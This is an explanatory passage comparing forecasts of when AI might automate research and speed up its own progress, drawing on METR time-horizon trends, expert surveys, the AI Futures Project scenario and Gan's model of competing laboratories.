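Published dates refer to different events, so they can't simply be averaged. OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a company goal for a system, not a forecast of how much faster research would go. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. By the definitions above, either system could exist without a self-sustaining acceleration in research.

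Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do research projects lasting months by mid-2028 if METR's time horizon keeps doubling about every three months, as it has since 2024. The horizon would then double seven times between September 2026 and June 2028, a 128-fold increase. At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, it would double three times, an eightfold increase. The horizon is also the length of test tasks at which AI succeeds 50% of the time, and a company that relied on AI for a months-long project would want a higher success rate.

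Few forecasts address the acceleration itself. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) gave 8%. This threshold is demanding because, with the growth rates from Genewein and colleagues and no change in chips or spending, algorithms would have to improve more than five times as fast as they do now.

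These odds are also more than a year old. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which should raise the odds somewhat. But one company's benchmark scores are not the same as effective compute across the industry, and a single doubling of the pace doesn't show that the pace will keep rising.

The AI Futures Project has published a scenario in which the last stage, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field, takes 18 months. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses this scenario as an assumption in an economic model of competing laboratories. The 18 months is about as long as Chan and colleagues' path to a tenfold pace, but the agreement means little because the figure is a judgement that Gan doesn't test.

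In Gan's model, the companies' own decisions can change the date. In the 18-month case, each company puts half of its compute into making its models more capable. Halving that share delays the end point by only about four months, because the stock of chips keeps growing and extra research compute has diminishing returns. If the companies had to follow a common rule that minimised their joint losses from delay and catastrophe, the same stage would take 69 months. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions about risk and competition, but a forecast based only on technical trends could be wrong by years if governments or companies decided to slow down.
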